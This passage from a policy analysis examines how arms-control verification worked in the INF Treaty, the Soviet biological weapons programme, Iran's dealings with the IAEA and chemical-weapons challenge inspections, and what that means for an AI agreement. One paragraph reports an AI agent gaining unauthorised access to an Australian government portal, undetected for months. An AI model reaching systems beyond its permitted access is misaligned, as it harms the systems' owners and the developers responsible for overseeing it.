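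Iran's nuclear talks, another of Vaynman's cases, show how the two conditions can interact. In 2009, after a disputed election and mass protests, Iranian negotiators provisionally accepted a plan to send uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The upheaval may have made this acceptance possible, but it also left behind factions that helped defeat the plan. President Ahmadinejad's domestic opponents attacked it, and Iran backed out. After Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013, Iran concluded an interim deal that year and a full agreement with extensive inspections in 2015.

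### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 is Vaynman's main example of risking. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach all of Western Europe, and NATO decided to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles there in response. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. Many officials expected Moscow to reject the offer, and it did. The Soviet Union left the talks in November 1983 as the American missiles arrived.

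Three Soviet leaders died between 1982 and 1985, so a new leader alone was evidently not enough to bring agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, replaced many senior officials and began to give up established policy positions. In February 1987 he dropped the demand that a missile treaty wait for limits on American missile defence.

American officials disagreed about what Gorbachev wanted. Secretary of State George Shultz thought he was a different kind of leader, worth dealing with. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, suspected he wanted time to rebuild Soviet power. They still disagreed on 10 September 1987, when President Reagan met his advisers. The first item on their list of unresolved treaty issues was how much verification to demand. Vaynman recounts that the advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate.

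Soviet officials also followed American politics, and in late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers wrote memos on Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's midterm losses. Vaynman infers that they wondered whether a weakened president was now serious about limits, but acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

Early in 1987, Washington demanded very broad inspection rights. The demand became a problem when Moscow signalled that it would accept very intrusive inspection. American intelligence agencies and the armed services then faced having Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites, and defence companies feared for their designs. By late August, before the Miami meeting, the administration had retreated to a narrower plan. A practical test for any inspection demand, then, is whether the state making it would accept the same visit at home.

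The retreat was easier because the two sides had by then agreed to destroy every missile in the class. An earlier plan would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe, so to prove a violation, inspectors who found a missile would have had to show that its warheads took the total above 100. Under a total ban, a single missile would be proof. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban needs closer monitoring than a cap, but a ban can also make the evidence easier to interpret.

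The treaty and its inspection protocol set up five kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Purpose | Number or timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Check each side's declared missiles and equipment | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles | During the three-year elimination period |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site has stopped all banned activity | After the site's missiles and equipment have gone |
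| Short-notice | Look for banned missiles at current or former declared sites | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
| Factory-gate | Check what leaves one missile plant in each country | Continuous, for up to 13 years |

The short-notice quota allowed each side 185 inspections in total. The inspecting state named the site only after its team had arrived in the country, and the host then had nine hours to get the team there. The quota covered declared bases and support sites but not missile factories. Inspections did not cover undeclared sites, so each side still depended on satellites and other intelligence to find a secret base.

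Factory-gate monitoring dealt with the risk that a banned missile could leave a factory looking like a legal one. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20. They could scan missile containers with imaging equipment and look inside a limited number of them each year. Soviet inspectors did similar work at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. At both plants, inspectors checked what came out but did not tour the production lines.

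The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a total of 2,692 missiles by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty's 1991 deadline. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the Dutch security research institute HCSS (2024), the United States withdrew in 2019 after Russia violated the treaty.

Vaynman argues that doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible. The sequence of events fits this argument. In the early 1980s, when each side was sure the other was hostile, they reached no agreement, but as they became less certain they agreed to a treaty with intrusive monitoring. But Gorbachev also changed Soviet policy, and if his concessions were decisive, uncertainty about his motives may have mattered little. The September dispute supports Vaynman's argument because it shows that Washington was still unsure of Gorbachev three months before the signing.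 However, a president who fully trusted him might have demanded the same inspections to satisfy the Senate.

### Why hawks win consent more easily

The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, with 91% of voting Republicans in favour. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", so few people could accuse him of being soft on it. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that such a president can win consent with fewer concessions than a dove could. In their account, a dove can also get a treaty approved but has to offer more in return, usually higher military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

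In their model, the president knows whether the rival will keep its promise, but most senators do not. Each politician values a level of military effort according to

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

- m is the share of its resources that the politician's own state spends on the military.
- f is the share that the rival spends.
- g is how much the politician cares about gains against the rival compared with spending at home. Hawks have a higher g.

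The first part of the formula is what remains for use at home. The second is the state's share of whatever the two countries are competing over. Suppose both states spend 20% and a treaty would cut this to 10%. Let g be 0.80 for a hawk and 0.45 for a dove. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

| | No treaty | Both sides cut | The rival cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
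| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

A hawkish president prefers the treaty only if the rival complies, so when one signs, senators can infer that the president expects compliance. A dovish president would rather make cuts even if the rival cheats, so senators learn nothing about the rival from a dovish president's signature.

A dovish president can overcome other senators' doubts about a treaty by winning over a senator who specialises in defence and knows the facts. Such specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues and can ask for a concession in return. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium and show that the specialist's endorsement can reassure other senators even when everyone knows about the concession, because the specialist would demand far more to support a treaty with a country that is likely to cheat.

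The voting record suggests that Republican presidents win Senate approval for arms control more easily than Democrats do. Of the 15 American agreements with Moscow since 1945 that Kreps and colleagues list, the Senate approved all nine signed by Republicans and four of the six signed by Democrats. These numbers are too small to prove much, because if the two failures had fallen at random among the 15 agreements, both would have been Democratic ones about one time in seven.

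They therefore rely mainly on comparing two pairs of agreements on long-range nuclear weapons. They chose the two agreements in each pair to have similar terms and come from a similar period, but under presidents of different parties.

| Agreement | President | Result in the Senate | Main price at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | Weapons programmes that the administration wanted anyway |
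| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Withdrawn before a vote | Defence spending growth of about 4%, up from the 3% Carter had requested |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | 95–0 | Very little |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation |

SALT II came close to approval. Senator Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whose lead others followed on defence, offered his support if military spending grew by 4% to 5% a year. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of around 4% on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on the vote. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist cited by Kreps and colleagues, believes the treaty would have passed if the vote had been held in August.

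Obama bargained with Jon Kyl, a Republican senator with a long record of opposing arms control. The administration promised $80 billion for modernisation in May 2010 and a further $4.1 billion in November, which brought the ten-year total to about $85 billion. Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the funding and won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker. The $85 billion is an upper estimate of what Obama paid for Republican support, because he agreed that some modernisation was necessary. He said, however, that it was more than he would have chosen to spend.

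A trusted hawk may win approval for a poorly verified agreement, while senators examine a dove's stronger safeguards more closely. SORT contained no inspection system and relied on the one in START I, an older treaty that would expire first. Senator John Kerry called this a "gaping hole", but the Senate voted 50 to 45 against his attempt to strengthen verification and then approved the treaty unanimously. New START, which had a new inspection system, met far more resistance.

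Other differences between the cases could explain part of the result. Russia had invaded Georgia two years before New START, and the American parties had moved further apart since 2002. Kreps and colleagues accept that partisanship and genuine hawkishness are nearly impossible to distinguish, since a senator may oppose a treaty simply to deny the other party a success. They measure hawkishness by a senator's general left–right position, which places Nunn slightly to the dovish side of the deciding senator. In their model, however, the endorser who demands something in return for support is more hawkish than that senator. All four cases are also American, so they give little guidance on how a Chinese leader wins consent.

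An agreement on AI would probably face the same demand for payment in Washington. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to imagine an arms control deal that no significant faction in Congress would oppose. A president could try to avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by signing an executive agreement, but might still need majorities in Congress to put it into effect.

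The usual payment to hawks, more military spending, could also be more dangerous for an AI agreement than it was for nuclear ones. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama promised such spending, and Kreps and colleagues assume in their model that the foreign state does not react to these payments. If a president won over hawks by funding large new military data centres, Daley's rule on declaring large training runs would allow it, since the rule does not cap computing power. But China would see American capacity growing while being asked to open its own sites to monitoring, and might decide that the agreement was no longer safe.

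## What if the government that signs does not control the programme?

A government's consent to an agreement does not ensure that the people who run a dangerous AI programme will obey it. If inspectors find a violation, the right response depends on whether the state's leader did not know about it, knew but could not stop it, or wanted the work to continue and is blaming rivals at home.

| The leader | Evidence that would point to this | Response most likely to help |
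| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not know | False reports to the leader, then an investigation and dismissals once the truth comes out | Show the leader the proof |
| Knows but cannot compel | Orders that nobody carries out, and disobedient officials who keep their jobs | Deal directly with those who control the sites, or give the leader something to offer them |
| Uses division as an excuse | Steady funding for the work, and a leader who gets the same officials to obey on other matters | Raise the cost of refusing |

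Most evidence of who controls a programme is in private orders, internal reports and budgets, which foreigners rarely see. They usually see only that a site is closed, and can infer little from that about who closed it. If the inspecting state guesses wrong, it may show its proof to a leader who is behind the violation, who can then work out which site to clean up. It may also put so much pressure on a leader who is struggling to control the army that the leader falls.

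A hypothetical example shows how much an inspecting state could learn by giving a leader proof of a secret site. Suppose the state starts out thinking that three explanations are equally likely: the leader did not know about the site, cannot compel the officials responsible, or is using them as an excuse. It expects the leader to dismiss those officials 60% of the time in the first case, 20% in the second and 5% in the third.

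| What the leader does | Did not know | Cannot compel | Uses an excuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismisses the officials | 71% | 24% | 6% |
| Keeps them | 19% | 37% | 44% |

If the leader dismissed the officials involved, that would be strong evidence that the leader had not known. If the officials stay, the leader is more likely to have known, but the inspecting state still cannot tell whether the leader is too weak to remove them or is only pretending not to have known.

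### The hidden Soviet programme

Even historians with access to internal papers find it hard to place the last Soviet leader in this table. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in April 1972, a few months after its leaders approved a huge expansion of their programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some, and the rest belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. Britain's draft of the convention had included on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed it.

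The Soviet state also hid the programme from most of its own officials. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a study from the US National Defense University, the programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Probably only a few people in the military's General Staff knew of it around 1970. Leonid Brezhnev and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, left military decisions to the Defence Ministry, so a later leader would have had to rely on the people hiding the programme for information about it.

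In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Western intelligence had already collected a good deal of evidence, but senior policymakers did not take notice until he gave his account.

Soviet papers made public in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) suggest that the Foreign Ministry had little power over biological weapons. Its proposal in January 1990 was modest. It wanted to tell the West that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which began with a leak from a military plant, was under investigation, and to exchange some information with the United States. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected on 10 January. A deputy foreign minister withdrew the wording the next day, and two party officials complained that he had no right to disclose such things.

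The American and British ambassadors protested formally on 14 May. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo at Gorbachev's request. Hoffman thinks the memo is so selective that it proves Soviet officials were lying to their own president. According to slides published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011), Gorbachev told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, in June that Soviet facilities worked in this field "but not quite in this direction".

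Hoffman is unsure how much Gorbachev knew before the memo. Leitenberg has no doubt that Gorbachev knew of an illegal programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders, and he cites Politburo papers that discuss it from November 1986. But Leitenberg also says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev. The summary of a longer history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas describes Gorbachev as trying and failing to end the programme. He looks misinformed, powerless or deceitful depending on the date and the document, and Western governments had none of these papers in 1990.

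Under pressure, Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, described them in his 2002 chapter *The Trilateral Agreement*. The long negotiations over terms gave Soviet officials time to clean the sites and prepare cover stories. The experts visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, their hosts used quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said its milling machines were for grinding salt. A deputy director of Biopreparat who had been on the Soviet side during the visits later defected too and confirmed the deception.

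### Yeltsin's promise

Boris Yeltsin led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted that the offensive programme had existed and had continued until March 1992. He promised the American and British leaders that he would abolish it and dismiss the military officials who had run it, and in April he issued a decree outlawing such work. He apparently assumed that the decree would be enough, but Leitenberg reports that the officials who had advised him in January to continue the programme kept their positions.

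By late summer, American officials suspected that Yeltsin did not fully control the programme and that military officials had hidden parts of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow*. In September, senior officials from Russia, the United States and Britain met in Moscow and agreed on the Trilateral Statement. In it, Russia reported that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%.

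Russia also agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to create working groups that would address visits among other subjects, according to the text in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Leitenberg goes further than the text when he describes the statement as a Russian commitment to open the Defence Ministry's facilities too. Russia's firm promise therefore did not cover the military sites, where the authority of Yeltsin's government was most in doubt.

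*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reported that the State Department's spokesman was convinced that Yeltsin was sincere. A senior American official came home more confident that the Russian military obeyed civilian direction. He also doubted that the Russians he had met knew everything that had happened over the previous 20 years, and this doubt proved more accurate than his confidence in civilian control.

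Yeltsin had also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. When it met in November 1992, the foreign observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the investigators concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong. American and British experts went to four more sites in 1993 and 1994. That brought the total under the agreement to five, all non-military, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament. At three of the sites they found signs of biological activity after 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. The Russians defined a site by its legal boundaries, so the visitors could enter an adjoining organisation's buildings only if they gave up one of the four sites they were entitled to see.

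The military sites never opened. According to Hansard, a British minister later told Parliament that a single working group had met twice, both times in 1994. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the collapse of the talks, and Yeltsin for ignoring repeated appeals from President Clinton. Kelly also faults the Western side, where other business with Moscow seemed more likely to succeed, political attention faded, and a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 went unanswered. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

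Yeltsin comes closest to the leader who knows about a programme but cannot make the people running it obey, though he may have been able to overrule the generals and decided against the confrontation. Either way, his promise was only as reliable as his willingness to dismiss the people in charge and open their buildings. Washington and London could have asked for one dismissal and one visit to a military laboratory as a first step. Both would have been easier to check than cuts to secret staff and budgets, and a failure to deliver would have revealed the problem in 1992.

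Outsiders had more success when they dealt with the institutes directly. American and European programmes helped the Biopreparat and agricultural sites convert to civilian work, and Leitenberg says this gave foreigners access to the sites and assurance that their work was now legitimate. Kelly is less satisfied, because such programmes rarely revealed what a site had done before and many of the old directors were still in charge.

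The American government did not fully control its agencies either. After President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971. He concludes that the false messages did not affect Soviet decisions.

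In 1994 Russia took its turn to visit sites in the United States. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before the company would open two sites. According to Kelly, the industry's anger was one reason the United States rejected a verification protocol for the biological weapons convention in 2001.

### Iran's divided authority

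Iran's president runs the civilian government, whose diplomats negotiate with the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Parliament can pass laws that restrict what the president may offer inspectors. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, answer to the Supreme Leader, who commands all the armed forces and makes the final decisions on nuclear policy. In a recording leaked in 2021, Mohammad Javad Zarif, then foreign minister, complained that the Guards' military aims had repeatedly taken priority over his diplomacy.

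Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, became a test of who could open a site to inspectors. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives there for a nuclear weapon. Early in 2012, inspectors asked to see a building at the complex. Iran refused, and satellite images then showed demolition and earth-moving around it. In May 2015, as talks on a wider nuclear deal neared their end, Khamenei announced that he would not allow inspections of military sites.

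Iran and the IAEA found a way around this in September 2015. Iranian technicians took the samples by wiping surfaces inside the building while the IAEA monitored them. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, then visited the building and said the procedure had protected the authenticity of the samples. Iranian officials could still tell critics at home that no foreign inspector had taken the samples.

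In December the IAEA reported two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. It also found that the evidence did not support Iran's account of what the building was for, and that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined verification. The delay of three and a half years probably did more damage to verification than the choice of who took the swipe samples, which critics concentrated on.

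The nuclear deal of July 2015 set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over IAEA access to undeclared sites in Iran. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach agreement. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had 7 days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. Five votes were enough for a decision, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

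A deadline prevents a state from stalling indefinitely without breaking the agreement, and it gives a president facing reluctant generals a date and a penalty to cite. It does not show why the state is refusing. Nobody is publicly known to have used the procedure. Its length suited nuclear material, which leaves traces that are hard to remove from a building. An AI developer could erase computer logs within minutes, so a similar clause for data centres would have to require the developer to preserve logs from the moment of the request.

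### Cameras without access to the recordings

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 but kept admitting inspectors. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that required the government to enrich uranium to 20% and to end the additional inspections unless sanctions eased within about two months. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy but had to carry it out.

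On 21 February 2021, two days before Iran was due to cut back inspections, it agreed on a compromise with the IAEA. The agency's cameras would continue recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the footage. It would hand the footage over if the United States lifted sanctions and erase it otherwise. Rouhani could argue that he was obeying parliament, while the IAEA hoped to fill the gap in its knowledge later. Members of parliament were unconvinced and voted the next day to refer him to the judiciary.

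The arrangement allowed time for talks, but inspectors would get the evidence only if the talks succeeded. Iran extended it by a month and then let it lapse. In September 2021 Iran let inspectors service the cameras and replace the storage media, though the recordings stayed in Iran. By then an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj had damaged the cameras there. Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it. The agency still did not have the recordings when war broke out in 2025, and said it could no longer work out how many centrifuges Iran had produced.

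### The breakdown since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. The agency set out this sequence in a report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

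President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the IAEA, although the agency insists that Iran's obligations cannot be suspended. Iran's foreign minister nevertheless signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September with the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, setting out procedures for inspecting all declared sites. On 20 November the agency's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and that same day Iran declared that the Cairo agreement was over. By then inspectors had made about a dozen visits since June, Grossi told the Financial Times in an interview summarised in TRT World's *IAEA*. They had not visited the bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

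A second war began on 28 February 2026. Its first strikes killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium. WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Grossi as saying that the text explicitly provided for IAEA supervision. But Iran's foreign ministry denied that any inspections of the bombed sites were planned, a day after Vice-President JD Vance had discussed them.

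By mid-November, inspectors still had no access to those sites. In September the board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The last verified estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms at 60% purity, dates from 13 June 2025. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the following day, when the attacks began.

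The IAEA still watches Iranian sites from a distance, but Grossi told the Security Council in October that this could not replace access, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. Without the missing information, the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to weapons, though this does not prove that it has.

The Cairo agreement dealt with practical worries, such as contamination and the safety of damaged buildings. Grossi said on 18 November 2026 that Iran now wanted a wider political settlement before inspectors could return, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). Three days earlier, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, had said that Iran would refuse access until its conditions were met and the war ended permanently. He also suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked.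 His suspicion is another example of the transparency-security trade-off, in a state whose enemies have already bombed its declared sites.

These refusals look more like bargaining than a loss of control, because officials openly say what they want in return. The suspension law gives them a legal reason to refuse, but the government signed the Cairo agreement two months after the law took effect, so the law evidently did not rule out every agreement. Pezeshkian may also have signed a memorandum in June that others prevented him from carrying out, and the public evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Any evidence of bargaining would apply only to this period, since Rouhani does seem to have been overruled in 2020.

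### What AI developers know before their governments do

A government that relies on private AI developers may be the last to learn of a problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI discovered this in August, one to three months later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days. Even an honest government could not have declared the incident before the developer discovered it.

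Large training runs pose a different problem, because a company can hardly use thousands of chips for weeks without noticing. Under Daley's rule on declaring such runs, the likelier failure is that someone in the company or a military laboratory knows about a run and does not tell the ministry responsible. An agreement therefore has to bind data centre operators directly, as Daley's record-keeping duties would. The Trilateral Statement shows the risk of leaving military operators for later talks, which may never open.

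A law that sets reporting deadlines also needs to require developers to look for problems. If the deadline is counted only from discovery, a developer that monitors its agents badly can report an incident months after it happened and still obey the law. Under a rule requiring notice within three days of discovery, Canberra would have learned of the access by early September at the latest, but not in June, when it took place.

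Duties on operators would also help an inspecting state judge who controls the programme. If the other government fines a company or dismisses a laboratory director for hiding a run, the inspecting state has some evidence of that government's control. It would still have to consider whether the government had picked a scapegoat. Repeated failures to punish anyone would also be informative.

### Reports from insiders

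Pasechnik had to leave his country to report a treaty violation. A protected channel would let an engineer tell the joint secretariat about an undeclared training run without defecting. Both states would have to make such reports legal in advance and protect the people who made them. To limit the risk to secrets, a report could contain only the site, the dates and the approximate number of chips, with nothing about the model's design.

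Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it and are willing to report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If 20 know, it is about 18%. Anyone hiding a violation therefore has a reason to keep the team small, which is harder for a large training run than for a small one.

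Real insiders may be far less willing than this to report violations. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed people at dozens of facilities, but its first defector came more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Fear explains part of the silence. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts that scientists also had to attend briefings where the secret police told them the United States was doing the same work. An engineer who believes the other side is cheating has little reason to report a violation at home. Each state would have to tell its own developers what the agreement forbids and show them that the rival is under inspection too.

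Insiders can also lie, and a government can plant a false report, as the FBI and the Army did with their double agent. The secretariat should therefore treat a report as grounds for checking a site and look for other evidence before accusing anyone. Western governments tested Pasechnik's account against intelligence and then against what the visiting experts saw.

### Records that outlast a dispute

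The 2021 compromise in Iran rightly aimed to keep collecting evidence while politicians argued about who could see it. Its weakness was that Iran held the only recordings and could remove the cameras. For data centres, the parties could store encrypted copies of the records in both countries, or with a third state, and divide the key so that neither party could read them alone. They would also need to agree in advance when the records must be opened. If release depends on the next political deal succeeding, as it did in Iran, the inspecting state may not have the evidence when it most needs it.

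A state that refuses to let records leave the country could accept a weaker safeguard. Each day the operator would compute a hash, a short code derived from that day's records, and send only the code to the other side. The code reveals almost nothing about the records, but if anyone later changes the records, they will no longer match it. This cannot prevent an operator from entering false records at the start or destroying records during a crisis. But when inspectors return, the operator must either produce records that match the codes or admit that they are gone.

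## How have inspectors entered secret sites without learning the secrets?

An inspector rarely needs to see everything at a site. A chemical inspector needs to know whether a plant makes nerve agent, not who its customers are. Since the 1990s, negotiators and physicists have designed procedures that let inspectors learn what they need without learning the rest. In some, sensitive equipment is covered. In others, inspectors measure only what enters and leaves the site, or use a machine to examine a secret object without seeing it directly.

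### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), makes routine visits to plants that states have declared. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any facility, declared or undeclared. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it may manage what the inspectors see.

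*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a treaty annex reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules. The accusing state must identify the site, describe the suspected violation and supply the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's executive council can block a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. Otherwise, the OPCW sends a small team that includes nobody from either state, although the accuser may send an observer. The timetable for an undeclared site is as follows.

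| Deadline | Step |
| --- | --- |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after landing | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another that encloses it |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the perimeter |
| 108 hours | The team gets access inside |

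A state that uses all the time allowed can keep the team outside for five days after learning the site's name. The inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it. At declared plants, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing before entry may take at most three hours.

While they wait, the inspectors can film the exits, check departing vehicles and take air, soil and wipe samples in a band 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars on the way out. This gap is tolerable when the contraband is as bulky as a reactor vessel or several tonnes of chemicals.

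Inside the site, the inspectors and their hosts negotiate access to each place. The hosts may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit sample tests to checking for certain listed chemicals, so that the inspectors do not learn the recipe for a commercial product. They may carry out some tasks themselves, much as Iranian technicians later wiped surfaces to collect samples at Parchin. But whenever the hosts restrict access, they must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

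A site may also be allowed to limit inspectors to some of its buildings or rooms, which the inspectors choose. Suppose a site has 40 rooms and the inspectors may enter any 10. If one room contains evidence of a violation, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If three rooms do, the chance of finding at least one is about 59%. The method protects most of the site and works best against violations that need a lot of space.

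The inspectors leave knowing whether they found banned chemicals or other signs of a violation in the places they could check. Their report must also assess how far the hosts cooperated. These rules were in place before anyone needed them, whereas Kofi Annan had to negotiate the terms for Iraq's presidential sites during a crisis.

No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. States are deterred partly because the information supporting a request can expose an intelligence source. They also risk being wrong, or looking wrong after the other side has had five days to clean up, and the accused state can retaliate with a request of its own. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states do not invoke the procedure when the violator is backed by a great power. They propose that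 an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would remove the political obstacle, but a sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many innocent sites.

The United States also gave itself ways to limit the procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the president may refuse any inspection in the country if it may threaten national security interests. The act also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis, so foreign laboratories cannot check the American result. If a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

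The warrant rule is compatible with the convention, which allows for constitutional limits on searches. The presidential veto goes further than the convention allows, because a state may protect secrets during an inspection but may not turn the inspectors away. If Congress attached the same veto to an AI agreement, China would have no assured access to any American data centre and would probably demand the same right to refuse inspections.

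### Covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA had a dispute over a plant that the agency already had the right to inspect. At Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, a state-owned company was preparing to enrich uranium for power stations. It used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Brazil's reactors need about 3.5% uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs 90% or more. Since centrifuges can produce either, the IAEA had to confirm that no uranium was being diverted.

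The Brazilian navy had designed the centrifuges, and Brazil said competitors would copy them. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes the secret as a design with two magnetic bearings instead of one. Foreign governments also had a long history of denying Brazil nuclear technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil’s Nuclear Kaleidoscope* recounts that the United States blocked the delivery of three centrifuges from West Germany in the 1950s and withdrew a guarantee of reactor fuel in the 1970s.

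When inspectors arrived in April 2004, Brazil let them monitor the uranium entering and leaving but hid many of the centrifuge components, the Arms Control Association reported. The centrifuges stood behind panels about two metres high, according to NotiSur's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004). The IAEA wanted to see more of the equipment to make sure nobody was diverting material.

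Measuring the inlet and outlet was not enough, because uranium could bypass both. Suppose the operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.7% is uranium-235. The plant turns this into 125 kg of fuel at 3.5% and 875 kg of waste at 0.3%. Both the total weight and the 7 kg of uranium-235 balance. If the operator secretly removes 10 kg of fuel, the inspectors will find a gap. But if the operator feeds in another 1,000 kg through a hidden pipe and draws off the product through a second one, the declared accounts will still balance.

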